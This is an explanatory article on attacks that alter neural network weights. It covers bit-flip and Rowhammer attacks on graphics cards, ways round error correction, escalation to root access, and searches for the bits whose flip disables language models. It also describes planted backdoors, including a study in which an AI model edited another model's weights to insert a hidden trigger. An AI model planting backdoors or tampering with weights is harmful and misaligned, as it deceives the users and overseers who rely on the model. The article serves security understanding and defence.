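# How tampering with neural network weights degrades predictions and enables malicious behaviour in deployed AI systems

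## What weights do and where they can be altered

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large table of stored numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one signal in the network affects the next. A training process adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs on example data are right, and the trained weights hold nearly everything the network has learned. A network that recognises a few spoken commands can work with about twenty thousand weights, while a small language model has a few billion. According to RAND (2024), the weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage.

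Anyone who can overwrite a network's weights can change what the system does without changing its code. The altered network is the same size as the original, loads the same way and runs at the same speed. It may fail on every input, on a single question, or only when an image contains a particular sticker.

### From inputs to a prediction

The part that repeats throughout a network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more stored number (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function f:

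z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the output is f(z).

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum z is 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, converts z to 0.70. A more common choice for f, the function applied to z, is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training also sets the biases, which RAND counts as weights.

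Neurons are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer, so changing one early weight can alter one neuron's output and, through that, an input to every neuron in the next layer. But if the neuron's sum was already negative, lowering it further leaves the ReLU's output at zero, and the change doesn't reach the next layer.

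The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. An image classifier scores each kind of object, and a language model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the answer with the highest score is also the most likely.

Take a last layer with two inputs, two classes and no biases. The inputs are 1 and 2. Class A has the weights 0.5 and 0.25, class B has 0.2 and 0.3:

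- A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0
- B scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8

A wins, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities of 55% for A and 45% for B. Raising just one of the four weights, B's second, from 0.3 to 0.45 brings B's score to 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and B wins by about 52% to 48%. With the inputs 2 and 1, though, A still wins after the change, by 1.25 to 0.85. An alteration can therefore reverse some answers and leave others unchanged, and someone who picks the weights carefully has a good deal of control over which answers change.

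### What one flipped bit does

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and a bit flip changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The harm depends on the number format and the bit's position in the row.

Training mostly uses floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent (the number's scale) and the rest hold the fraction (its digits). The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits and adds 15 to each exponent before storing it. The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent is stored as 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits changes the stored value to 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

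Here is what single flips in A's first weight do to the example, with the inputs still 1 and 2 and B still on 0.8:

| Flipped bit | New weight | Score of A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | A |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 | about 1.0005 | A |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 1.25 | A |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0.0 | B |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 32,768.5 | A |

The last row looks harmless only because A was already winning. With inputs of 0.1 and 5, the undamaged layer scores B above A, 1.52 to 1.3, while the damaged layer gives A a score of about 3,278. In the damaged layer, A wins whenever the first input is clearly positive and loses whenever it is clearly negative, regardless of the second input and the other three weights.

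*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits that is common in language models. Flipping the sign bit causes an error of twice the weight's size, and flipping a fraction bit causes an error of at most half the weight's size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies the weight by 2 to the power 2ᵖ if the bit changes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same factor if the bit changes from 1 to 0. Shrinking a weight towards zero usually does far less harm than enlarging it. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which includes most weights in a trained network, so flipping it enlarges them enormously. For example, it changes 0.5 to 2¹²⁷, or roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

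Ko and colleagues also flipped bits at random in the weights and intermediate values of running models. With one bit in a billion wrong, the image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy, while the language model Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing. They suspect the difference comes from the internal design of language models, which can carry one corrupted value through many layers. Model size probably explains much of it too. At that rate, ResNet-50's roughly 25 million weights would contain less than one flipped bit on average, while the Llama model's eight billion would contain nearly 130. ResNet-50 collapsed in most runs at one bit in ten million, or about 40 flips in its weights, so the two models look much less different when compared by number of flipped bits.

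Many deployed systems use quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a limited set of values. In the usual 8-bit version, each weight becomes a whole number from −128 to 127, and a group of weights shares one multiplier, called the scale. With a scale of 0.05, the four weights in the example become 10, 5, 4 and 6. The top bit sets the sign and counts for −128, so flipping it in 5 (00000101) gives 5 − 128 = −123. A's second weight then falls from 0.25 to −6.15, A's score falls to −11.8, and B wins. Flipping a lower bit changes a weight by less, but it can still change the answer. If the lowest bit of B's 6 is flipped, the 6 becomes 7, B scores 0.9 and A still wins. If the bit worth 8 is flipped instead, the 6 becomes 14, B scores 1.6 and B wins.

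A flip can therefore change an 8-bit weight by only a limited amount. No flip in the example can push a weight beyond −6.4 or 6.35, whereas a floating-point weight can become extremely large or, as *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) points out, infinite. According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), the worst error in an integer grows as 2ᴮ, where B is the number of bits, while the worst error in a floating-point number grows as 2 to the power 2ᴱ, where E is the number of exponent bits. The limit for an 8-bit weight also depends on the scale. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) notes that the same flip at the same position can change two models by different amounts because their scales differ.

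I would be wrong to call quantised models safe on that account, one might say, and the measurements agree.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that quantised networks still keep a few numbers, such as the biases, at higher precision. Flipping one random bit among those numbers reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a random flip among its 8-bit weights was zero. A typical high-precision flip also noticeably changed 54% of the network's intermediate values, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight. The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the bits in the image classifiers tested, so an accidental flip will nearly always land somewhere harmless, but an attacker can target the higher-precision numbers.

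### Who can write to the weights

Weights pass through several places between training and use, and different people have access to each.

During training, the weights sit in the developer's storage. The training program constantly updates them and periodically saves a checkpoint, a file or set of files holding all the model's weights. Project researchers and storage administrators can usually change files there, as can anyone using their stolen passwords. Outside suppliers have a less direct route, through the code they provide. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists control of the source code, including third-party libraries, among an attacker's possible capabilities. Developers have worried about insiders for some time. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an OpenAI statement from October 2023 that it was investing in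 safeguards against insider threats and kept its unreleased weights within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A RAND newsletter also advises companies to let fewer people near the weights. Both mainly concern theft, and a limit on copying does not by itself stop an authorised engineer from replacing a saved file with an altered one.

An open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who alters it can upload the new version under another name, but normally cannot replace the publisher's copy without the publisher's account or help from someone at the hosting site. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) assumes an attacker of this general sort, with write access before the model reaches its users. Other developers often start from a published checkpoint, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights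 change. A hidden fault can survive fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes altered image models that passed their faults on to the classifiers other people built from them. These risks explain the interest in provenance, the record of where a checkpoint came from and what anyone has done to it, and in model signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature showing who issued the file and that it has not changed since.

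The organisation that runs the model then copies the checkpoint to a server's disk. The organisation's system administrators and deployment software can write to that disk, as can an intruder with enough privileges and possibly staff at the cloud company that owns the machine. None of these people has to work for the model's developer. A change to the checkpoint on disk persists after a restart because the server loads the altered file again.

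Finally, the server copies the weights into memory, where the processor reads them. The program serving the model can write to its own memory, and an administrator can usually interfere with that program. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists voltage glitches, lasers and electromagnetic interference as physical ways to disturb weights in memory chips or in the processor's own small memories. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip by rapidly reading neighbouring rows, and it needs neither physical access nor permission to write. The attacker in Abumandour and colleagues' study is an ordinary program that shares a machine with the model.

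In SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, Qiang Zeng of George Mason University said that a memory attack of this kind requires the attacker to know the model's weights and share a machine with it. The weights of published models are already available, and Zeng suggested that the shared machine could be a cloud server with several customers, or a computer whose browser runs both the attacker's code and the AI system. Abumandour and colleagues have since developed an attack that requires knowing the network's layout but none of its weights. However, their attack only degrades the model, and planting a precise behaviour is harder.

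A change in memory disappears when the server reloads a clean file. It doesn't alter the file on disk, so checking only that file won't reveal it. Memory errors can also change bits without an attacker. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta, on 16,384 graphics processors, in which memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct caused 72 interruptions. Server memory commonly has an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to let the hardware repair or report small errors.

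Someone who only sends questions to a chatbot has no write access at any of these points unless a flaw in the surrounding software gives it to them.

### What an attacker may be after

The simplest aim is to degrade the network's predictions in general. Bit-flip attacks can do this by deliberately flipping chosen bits of a model's weights in memory. Rahaman and colleagues cite one that flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in a quantised ResNet-18 and cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, about what guessing would achieve among a thousand kinds of object. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports a 99.4% fall in accuracy for ResNet-50 from a single flipped sign bit. Users tend to notice this kind of damage, which NIST classes as an availability breakdown because they lose a service they could rely on.

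An attack is harder to notice when the attacker aims to make the model wrong only on particular inputs and keep its other answers correct. Guo and colleagues altered language models in this way with fewer than 50 bit flips per attack. In their illustration, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but answers unrelated questions correctly. Anyone who asks who the first president was gets the false answer, and a tester would have to ask that question, or something close to it, to find the fault.

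A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph or an odd word at the end of a sentence. Anyone who knows the trigger can choose when the model misbehaves, and ordinary testing will miss the fault unless a test input happens to contain it. NIST classes both backdoors and wrong answers chosen by an attacker as integrity violations.

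Other attacks can produce similar symptoms by different means. In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, and training then produces bad weights. In input manipulation, the attacker leaves the weights alone and crafts an image or prompt that an intact network handles wrongly. An attacker who steals weights copies them, which leaves the original network working as before. NIST calls altering a model's weights "model poisoning", which is easy to confuse with data poisoning.

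### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that don't contain the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the hidden behaviour occurs. An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged and brings the attack success rate close to 100%.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edit the weights of a small language model that sorted news articles into four subjects. The edit changed 0.02% of the weights and was meant to make the small model label an article "Sports" whenever a certain word appeared at the end. Accuracy on 7,600 ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a loss of about 22 correct labels. On 1,710 articles about other subjects, with the trigger word added, the share labelled "Sports" rose from 0.94% before the edit to 100% after it. A model that labelled every article "Sports"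 would also score 100% on this test, but the rate at which the small model mislabelled ordinary articles as "Sports" rose only from 0.70% to 0.95%.

The "attack success rate" depends on which inputs are counted. Wang and colleagues left out articles that really were about sport. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey doesn't exclude such inputs, so an accurate, untampered model tested on four equally common subjects would show a rate of 25%. Abumandour and colleagues use the phrase differently, to mean the share of attempts that reduce a model to guessing.

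Language models often have no single right answer to count, so researchers also use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. *N-gram Language Models*, a Stanford textbook chapter, defines it as the probability the model gives to the whole text, raised to the power −1/N, where N is the number of words. Its example is a language with three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely choices for each word. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. If somebody altered the second model to give green 0.8 and red 0.1, every word in the text would have a probability of 0.1, and perplexity would rise to 10.

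Comparing perplexity before and after a change to the weights requires the same text and vocabulary. Because perplexity averages over a whole text, it detects general degradation well but may hardly change when an attacker has altered the answer to one question.

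## One flipped bit in graphics memory that ruins image classifiers

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers to that of random guessing by flipping one bit in one weight of each. The classifiers ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud companies also rent out. An ordinary program on the same card caused the flips, although it had no permission to write to the classifiers' memory. It used Rowhammer, an attack that researchers had studied in computers' main memory since 2014 but that nobody had made work on a separate graphics card.

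### How reading one row changes another

Main memory and graphics memory both hold each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read one cell, a chip has to open the whole row, which engineers call activating it. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. On the A6000, a full round of refreshing takes 23 milliseconds.

Opening, or activating, a row also drains a little charge from the rows near it. Normally the next refresh restores that charge. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to read as the opposite bit. Some cells use a charge to mean 1 and others use it to mean 0, so flips go in both directions. The weakest cell that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations. The usual protection, which stops programs from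 writing to one another's memory, doesn't help because the attacker's program only reads its own data.

Newer memory is more fragile. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older kind of main memory, to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Memory makers responded by building a tracker into the chips. It detects rows that programs open unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers can crowd out the row that matters by also opening many decoy rows.

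Researchers had studied bit-flip attacks on neural networks before anyone used Rowhammer on a graphics card. In 2019, Hong and colleagues simulated single bit flips in classifiers and found that almost half of the weights had a bit whose flip could do serious damage. A year later, *DeepHammer*, by Yao, Rakin and Fan, used Rowhammer in main memory to degrade networks with a series of chosen flips. Most networks run on graphics cards, however, so it mattered whether Rowhammer would work there too.

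### Why graphics cards looked harder to attack

An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows. NVIDIA doesn't publish this, and its cards hide the physical addresses even from an administrator. Graphics memory also takes about 300 nanoseconds to answer a request, compared with 60 for main memory, and is refreshed more often. A simple hammering program could manage only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. The attacker had to spread these across enough decoy rows to fill the tracker, which left too few for any single row to disturb its neighbours.

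The Toronto group mapped the memory's rows by timing many pairs of reads. Two reads take slightly longer when they need different rows in the same bank, a section of the chip that can have only one row open at a time. To make up for slow reads, the group sent many requests in parallel, which raised the rate to about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the memory's physical limit of 700,000. They also timed the reads to the refresh cycle so that the tracker kept missing the row that mattered.

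Lin and colleagues tested only three graphics cards. They explain that the memory on a card is soldered in place, so they couldn't swap modules as researchers who study main memory can, and that a card can cost thousands of dollars.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be able to run a program on the graphics card that holds the victim's model, but needs only ordinary user privileges. Some cloud systems let several customers take turns on one card, and one customer's data can stay in memory while another's program runs. Each turn typically lasts a quarter of a second, which is long enough to hammer a row of memory many times.

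The victim's weights must also lie on a weak cell. The attacker first hammers their own memory to find such cells, then frees the piece containing one and waits for the victim's program to receive it. This worked in the experiment because the victim used RAPIDS, a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. NVIDIA's standard method waits longer before reusing freed memory, and the group left attacks on it for later work.

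Finally, the card's error-correcting code (ECC) has to be off, because it repairs single flips. Systems with an A6000 normally leave ECC off, and in a later study the Toronto group found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off.

The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's weights, although Zeng said precise attacks of this kind require that knowledge. Lin and colleagues hit a weight at random and tried again if the damage was small.

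### Eight flips and five classifiers

The group hammered four memory banks on each of three cards, for 30 hours per bank. The A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory, produced eight flips, three in each of two banks and one in each of the other two. A laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, produced none. Neither did an A100, a server card with a different kind of memory.

The attack used four of the eight flips, all of which turned a 0 into a 1. It targeted five published classifiers that sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, with weights in the 16-bit format FP16. For each classifier and flip, the group made 50 attempts, which took about half an hour, and recorded the worst result. In each attempt, they shifted the model's position in memory by a random distance so that the same weak cell fell on a different weight.

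The table gives the percentage of test images for which the classifier's first choice was right. The letter in each flip's name identifies the memory bank.

| Classifier | Before | Flip D1 (exponent) | Flip D3 (exponent) | Flip B1 (fraction) | Flip B2 (fraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 56.66 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 72.22 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
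| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 77.20 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 69.88 | 69.84 |

Flips D1 and D3 lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points, to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Average accuracy still fell from about 90% to below 1% on an easier test, in which Lin and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the classifier's top five. The largest loss from B1 or B2 in any of the 50 attempts was 0.08 points.

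The difference depends on which bit of a weight the weak cell holds. Each FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so moving the model in memory changes which weight the flip hits but not the bit's position within the weight. D1 and D3 always hit the top exponent bit, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. A neuron with such a weight can produce an output thousands of times larger than normal. When later layers add this output to their sums, it outweighs everything the network has picked up from the image. B1 and B2 hit fraction bits, which change the weight far less.

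The table shows the worst of 50 attempts, so it overstates what one flip in a random weight would do. The damage grew with the number of attempts. With D1, the more damaging of two attempts removed about 20% of a classifier's accuracy on average, and the most damaging of eight removed more than 99%. A single attempt may well fail, but an attacker doesn't need many. Researchers had known since 2019 how to search for the most harmful bits, but this attack worked without that search, through luck and repeated attempts.

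The same attack did little damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of that format. The group expects that a longer search would find a suitable cell. A classifier that gets 999 pictures in 1,000 wrong is also easy to notice, and reloading the file from disk restores it, at least until the attacker starts again.

### NVIDIA's advice and what it costs

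The group reported the flaw to NVIDIA in January 2025. That July, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC for workstation and data centre cards from Volta to Blackwell, as listed in TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC would have corrected all eight flips because each was the only one in its row.

ECC's check bits take up about 6% of the memory on these cards, and fetching them uses some of the memory's bandwidth. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine learning programs, which helps explain why owners leave ECC off. They also suggested making it harder for an attacker to control where the victim's data is placed, for example with a memory manager that holds freed memory back for a while or hands it out in random order. Like ECC, this would use more memory.

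### From a random flip to control of the computer

An attacker using *GPUHammer* could damage a model but had little control over how. In April 2026, three papers, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, removed that limit by flipping bits outside the model's weights.

A graphics card keeps lists called page tables that translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. They also keep programs apart, because a program can reach only the locations its own page tables point to. The page tables are stored in the same graphics memory as programs' data. If an attacker flips the right bit in one of their own page tables, an entry can point to another of their page tables. The attacker can then edit that second table like ordinary data and gain access to all of the card's memory.

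At that point they can read or rewrite any weight of any model on the card, as often as they like. This allows attacks that require setting particular weights to particular values, including the planted backdoors in the next sections. They can also attack a model without changing its weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that does the arithmetic for neural networks, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the weights would not have revealed this attack, because they were unchanged. *GPUBreach* also used the same access to copy a language model's weights out of the card's memory.

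All three papers extended the attack from the graphics card to the computer it was plugged into. A graphics card can read and write main memory directly, but hardware called the IOMMU, when it is on, limits which parts the card can reach. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* worked only with the IOMMU off. *GPUBreach* worked with it on by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver relies on, in memory the card was allowed to write to. Bugs in the driver then gave the attackers root, meaning full administrator control. An attacker with root can also alter the checkpoint on disk, so a restart no longer undoes the damage.

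Anyone allowed to run a graphics program on a machine, such as a student on a laboratory workstation, could use these attacks to take over the whole machine, even if no strangers share the card. The *GeForge* team also produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a card for home computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. ECC stopped all of these attacks because they relied on single flips.

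### How GPUThor got past error correction

ECC on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. When the hardware reads a block, it recalculates the check byte and compares it with the stored one. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which, and the hardware flips it back. Two flips in a block produce a mismatch that no single flip could cause, so the hardware can only report an error. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip elsewhere in the block. The hardware then flips a correct bit, leaving four wrong bits in the block, and reports a successful correction.

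With eight flips in four banks, two in the same 16 bytes would be a freak event. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, therefore set out to produce far more flips. Earlier attacks had spent most of their activations on decoy rows, partly because a graphics card tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one. The group found a way to keep the requests separate and opened the important row about 6.6 times as often as before. They then ran the old and new methods on four workstation cards with ECC off, testing four banks on each:

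| Card | Flips, GPUHammer method | Flips, GPUThor | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |

News reports such as CyberInsider (2026) repeated the paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips than the first attack. That figure compares the new method on an A5000 with the old one on an A6000, a card much less prone to flips. When both methods are compared on the same card, the increase ranges from 143 times on the A5000 to about 2,600 times on the A6000. Even so, the most vulnerable card now has 377,000 flips per gigabyte, close to the 550,000 in the most vulnerable main memory.

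The group then switched ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000 again. They got 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, roughly one an hour, and one triple flip that it wrongly reported as corrected.

Detected errors alone are enough for sabotage, because each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets it, which can take about 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. Lin and colleagues estimate that a persistent attacker could keep a machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. A company serving a model to customers may worry more about this downtime than about a slightly wrong weight. After nine such errors in one bank, the card also reports itself as defective, so a dishonest owner could hammer their own card and claim a replacement under warranty.

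The group also used the errors to take control of the host computer. The triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on, because nothing crashed and the attack could continue as in *GPUBreach*. Detected errors were also usable, because the card keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after it finds one. In that time, if the IOMMU is off, a program can use the corrupted page table to reach main memory and make itself root. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places. Finding a usable error without triggering it took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

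The A6000 is the only card on which the group showed this working with ECC on, though The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that it works on all four. The group had rented the other three from a cloud company that didn't let customers switch ECC on. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, given its many double flips and two triple flips, but nobody has published the test. The version that also bypasses the IOMMU depends on a single triple flip on a single card. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, describes attacks of this kind as complex and largely theoretical. That seems fair for a cloud customer whose card has ECC on, but less so with ECC off. In that case, starting from scratch, the group gained full access to the card's memory in about a minute on each of the four cards, while the older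 method had needed almost 22 hours on the A6000.

ECC still makes it much harder to ruin a classifier by flipping bits in its weights directly. An attacker would have to get the weights onto one of the very few spots in memory where three bits flip together, and the flips would have to hit bits that affect the model's predictions. Someone able to do that would do better to attack the page tables, then use that access to rewrite the weights freely.

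### Server cards and shared cards

The largest models run mostly on server cards such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips close to the processor. No flips appeared on the A100 in 2025, and *GPUThor* produced none on an A30, another server card with HBM. It also produced none on several cards with GDDR6, including the A10, L4 and L40, so the type of memory alone doesn't determine whether the attack works.

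Bits in HBM can flip too. In laboratory tests, HBM2 chips flipped after around 20,000 activations, not many more than the A6000 needs. The chips in an A100 may have a better tracker, or cells that are harder to flip. They also have built-in error correction that repairs single flips before anyone can see them, so some flips may have gone unnoticed. Newer cards with HBM3 or GDDR7 have this correction too. Lin and colleagues expect it to make attacks harder but to fail when several bits flip in one block. Server cards from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that hit it, which limits the sabotage but doesn't prevent a triple flip that goes undetected.

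Google's cloud offers time-sharing as a standard feature, and NVIDIA supplies software for it, but there seems to be no public count of how many customers use either, so it is hard to say how often strangers share a card. Two NVIDIA features block the original attack between customers. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer a separate part of the memory hardware, so different customers' rows are never neighbours, and confidential computing mode reserves whole cards for one customer. University clusters are more clearly exposed, because many people routinely run their own programs on the same machines.

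OSG (2026), which pools such clusters for researchers, passed on NVIDIA's revised advice in August 2026. NVIDIA still recommends turning ECC on wherever a card supports it, but no longer treats it as sufficient. It also advises owners to check that the IOMMU is on and working, review who shares their cards, and use data centre products where security matters most. A new driver can't fully fix the problem, since the weakness is in the memory chips. NVIDIA adds that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer, though the triple flip that got past it suggests the protection is only partial.

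The company also tells owners to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Hammering a card with ECC on causes many corrected errors before it causes one an attacker can use, so a sudden rise is a good but incomplete warning sign. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. They would prefer memory that counts how often programs open each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The DDR5 main memory standard already includes this method, but A6000 owners can't add it to their existing chips.

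## A few bits that disable a large language model

Flipping a single bit can stop a large language model from giving any useful answer, even though the model has far more weights than the image classifiers in the graphics card experiments and most of them hardly matter individually. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Jaiswal and colleagues deleted 30% to 50% of the weights of pretrained models without retraining them, and the models still worked. Only a few bits can disable a model, but somebody with a copy of it can find one in under 20 minutes.

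Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, did this to seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They tested each model on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and on SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after one bit was flipped.

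| Model | MMLU, 16-bit model | SST-2, 16-bit model | MMLU, flips in 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 → 0 | 83 → 0 | 48 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 → 0 | 92 → 0 | 71 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 0 | 94 → 0 | 63 → 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 → 0 | 95 → 0 | 67 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 → 0 | 89 → 0 | 69 → 0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72 → 0 | 96 → 0 | 64 → 4 (five flips) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 → 0 | 96 → 0 | 79 → 8 |

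Each figure comes from 100 test questions and the most damaging of three runs, so the table shows how much damage a well-chosen flip can do. Random guessing would get about half of the SST-2 sentences right, so the models that scored zero had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

The changed weights would not have looked suspicious, because Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept each weight within the range of values already in its layer. Earlier attacks on floating-point models often flipped a top exponent bit, which could produce a weight large enough to crash the program. For a weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, the range rule excludes flipping the top exponent bit, and the largest change it permits is a sign flip to −0.5.

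### How an attacker finds the bit

A 14-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format has over 200 billion bits, too many to test one by one. Attackers start instead from the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. Training uses gradients to adjust weights so that the error falls. An attacker can use the same numbers to estimate which flip would raise it:

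change in error ≈ gradient × change in weight

If a weight has a gradient of 0.02 and a flip would change it by 1, the estimated harm is 0.02. If another weight has a gradient of 0.5 and a flip would change it by 0.1, the estimated harm is 0.05, so the smaller change probably does more harm.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and many flips are large ones. SBFA therefore uses it only to list the 100 most promising flips. It then makes each flip in turn, measures the model's accuracy and restores the bit. To save time, it doesn't score weights whose gradients are so small that even the largest change their layer allows would not make the list. For Qwen3-14B, this left 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights to score, and the whole search took about 18 minutes on one A100 graphics card.

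The idea goes back to *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which developed progressive bit search for quantised image classifiers. For each layer, the search flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the error and restores the bit. It then permanently flips the bit that raised the error most and starts again on the damaged network, because each flip changes the gradients of the remaining bits. This search found the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18. A hundred random flips in the same network lowered its accuracy by only 0.6%.

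Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv do without both data and gradients in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, which appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. Their simplest method sorts the weights in the first few layers by size and flips the signs of the largest. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by 2w. At the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so the next term of the estimate takes over:

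change in error ≈ ½ × H × (2w)² = 2Hw²

Here H measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight changes. If H is roughly equal across a layer, tampering with the largest weights does the most damage. The method prioritises early layers because every later layer then processes the error.

Two such flips lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%, and the model answered by repeating one stock sentence. Qwen3-4B was harder to break. Thirty flips in its first five blocks of layers hardly affected it, and the method needed 14 flips even when they could be anywhere in the model.

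Large weights are also a poor guide to the most damaging single bit. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Xiaomeng Wang and colleagues flipped the method's top 64 candidates in each of three 8-bit language models, one at a time. Only one of the 192 flips lowered accuracy by a tenth or more. AttentionBreaker, a search that uses sample text, found far more damaging bits in two of the three models. All 64 of its candidates in Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy by a tenth or more, and 62 of the 64 in Mistral-7B lowered it by at least half.

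### Why so few weights matter so much

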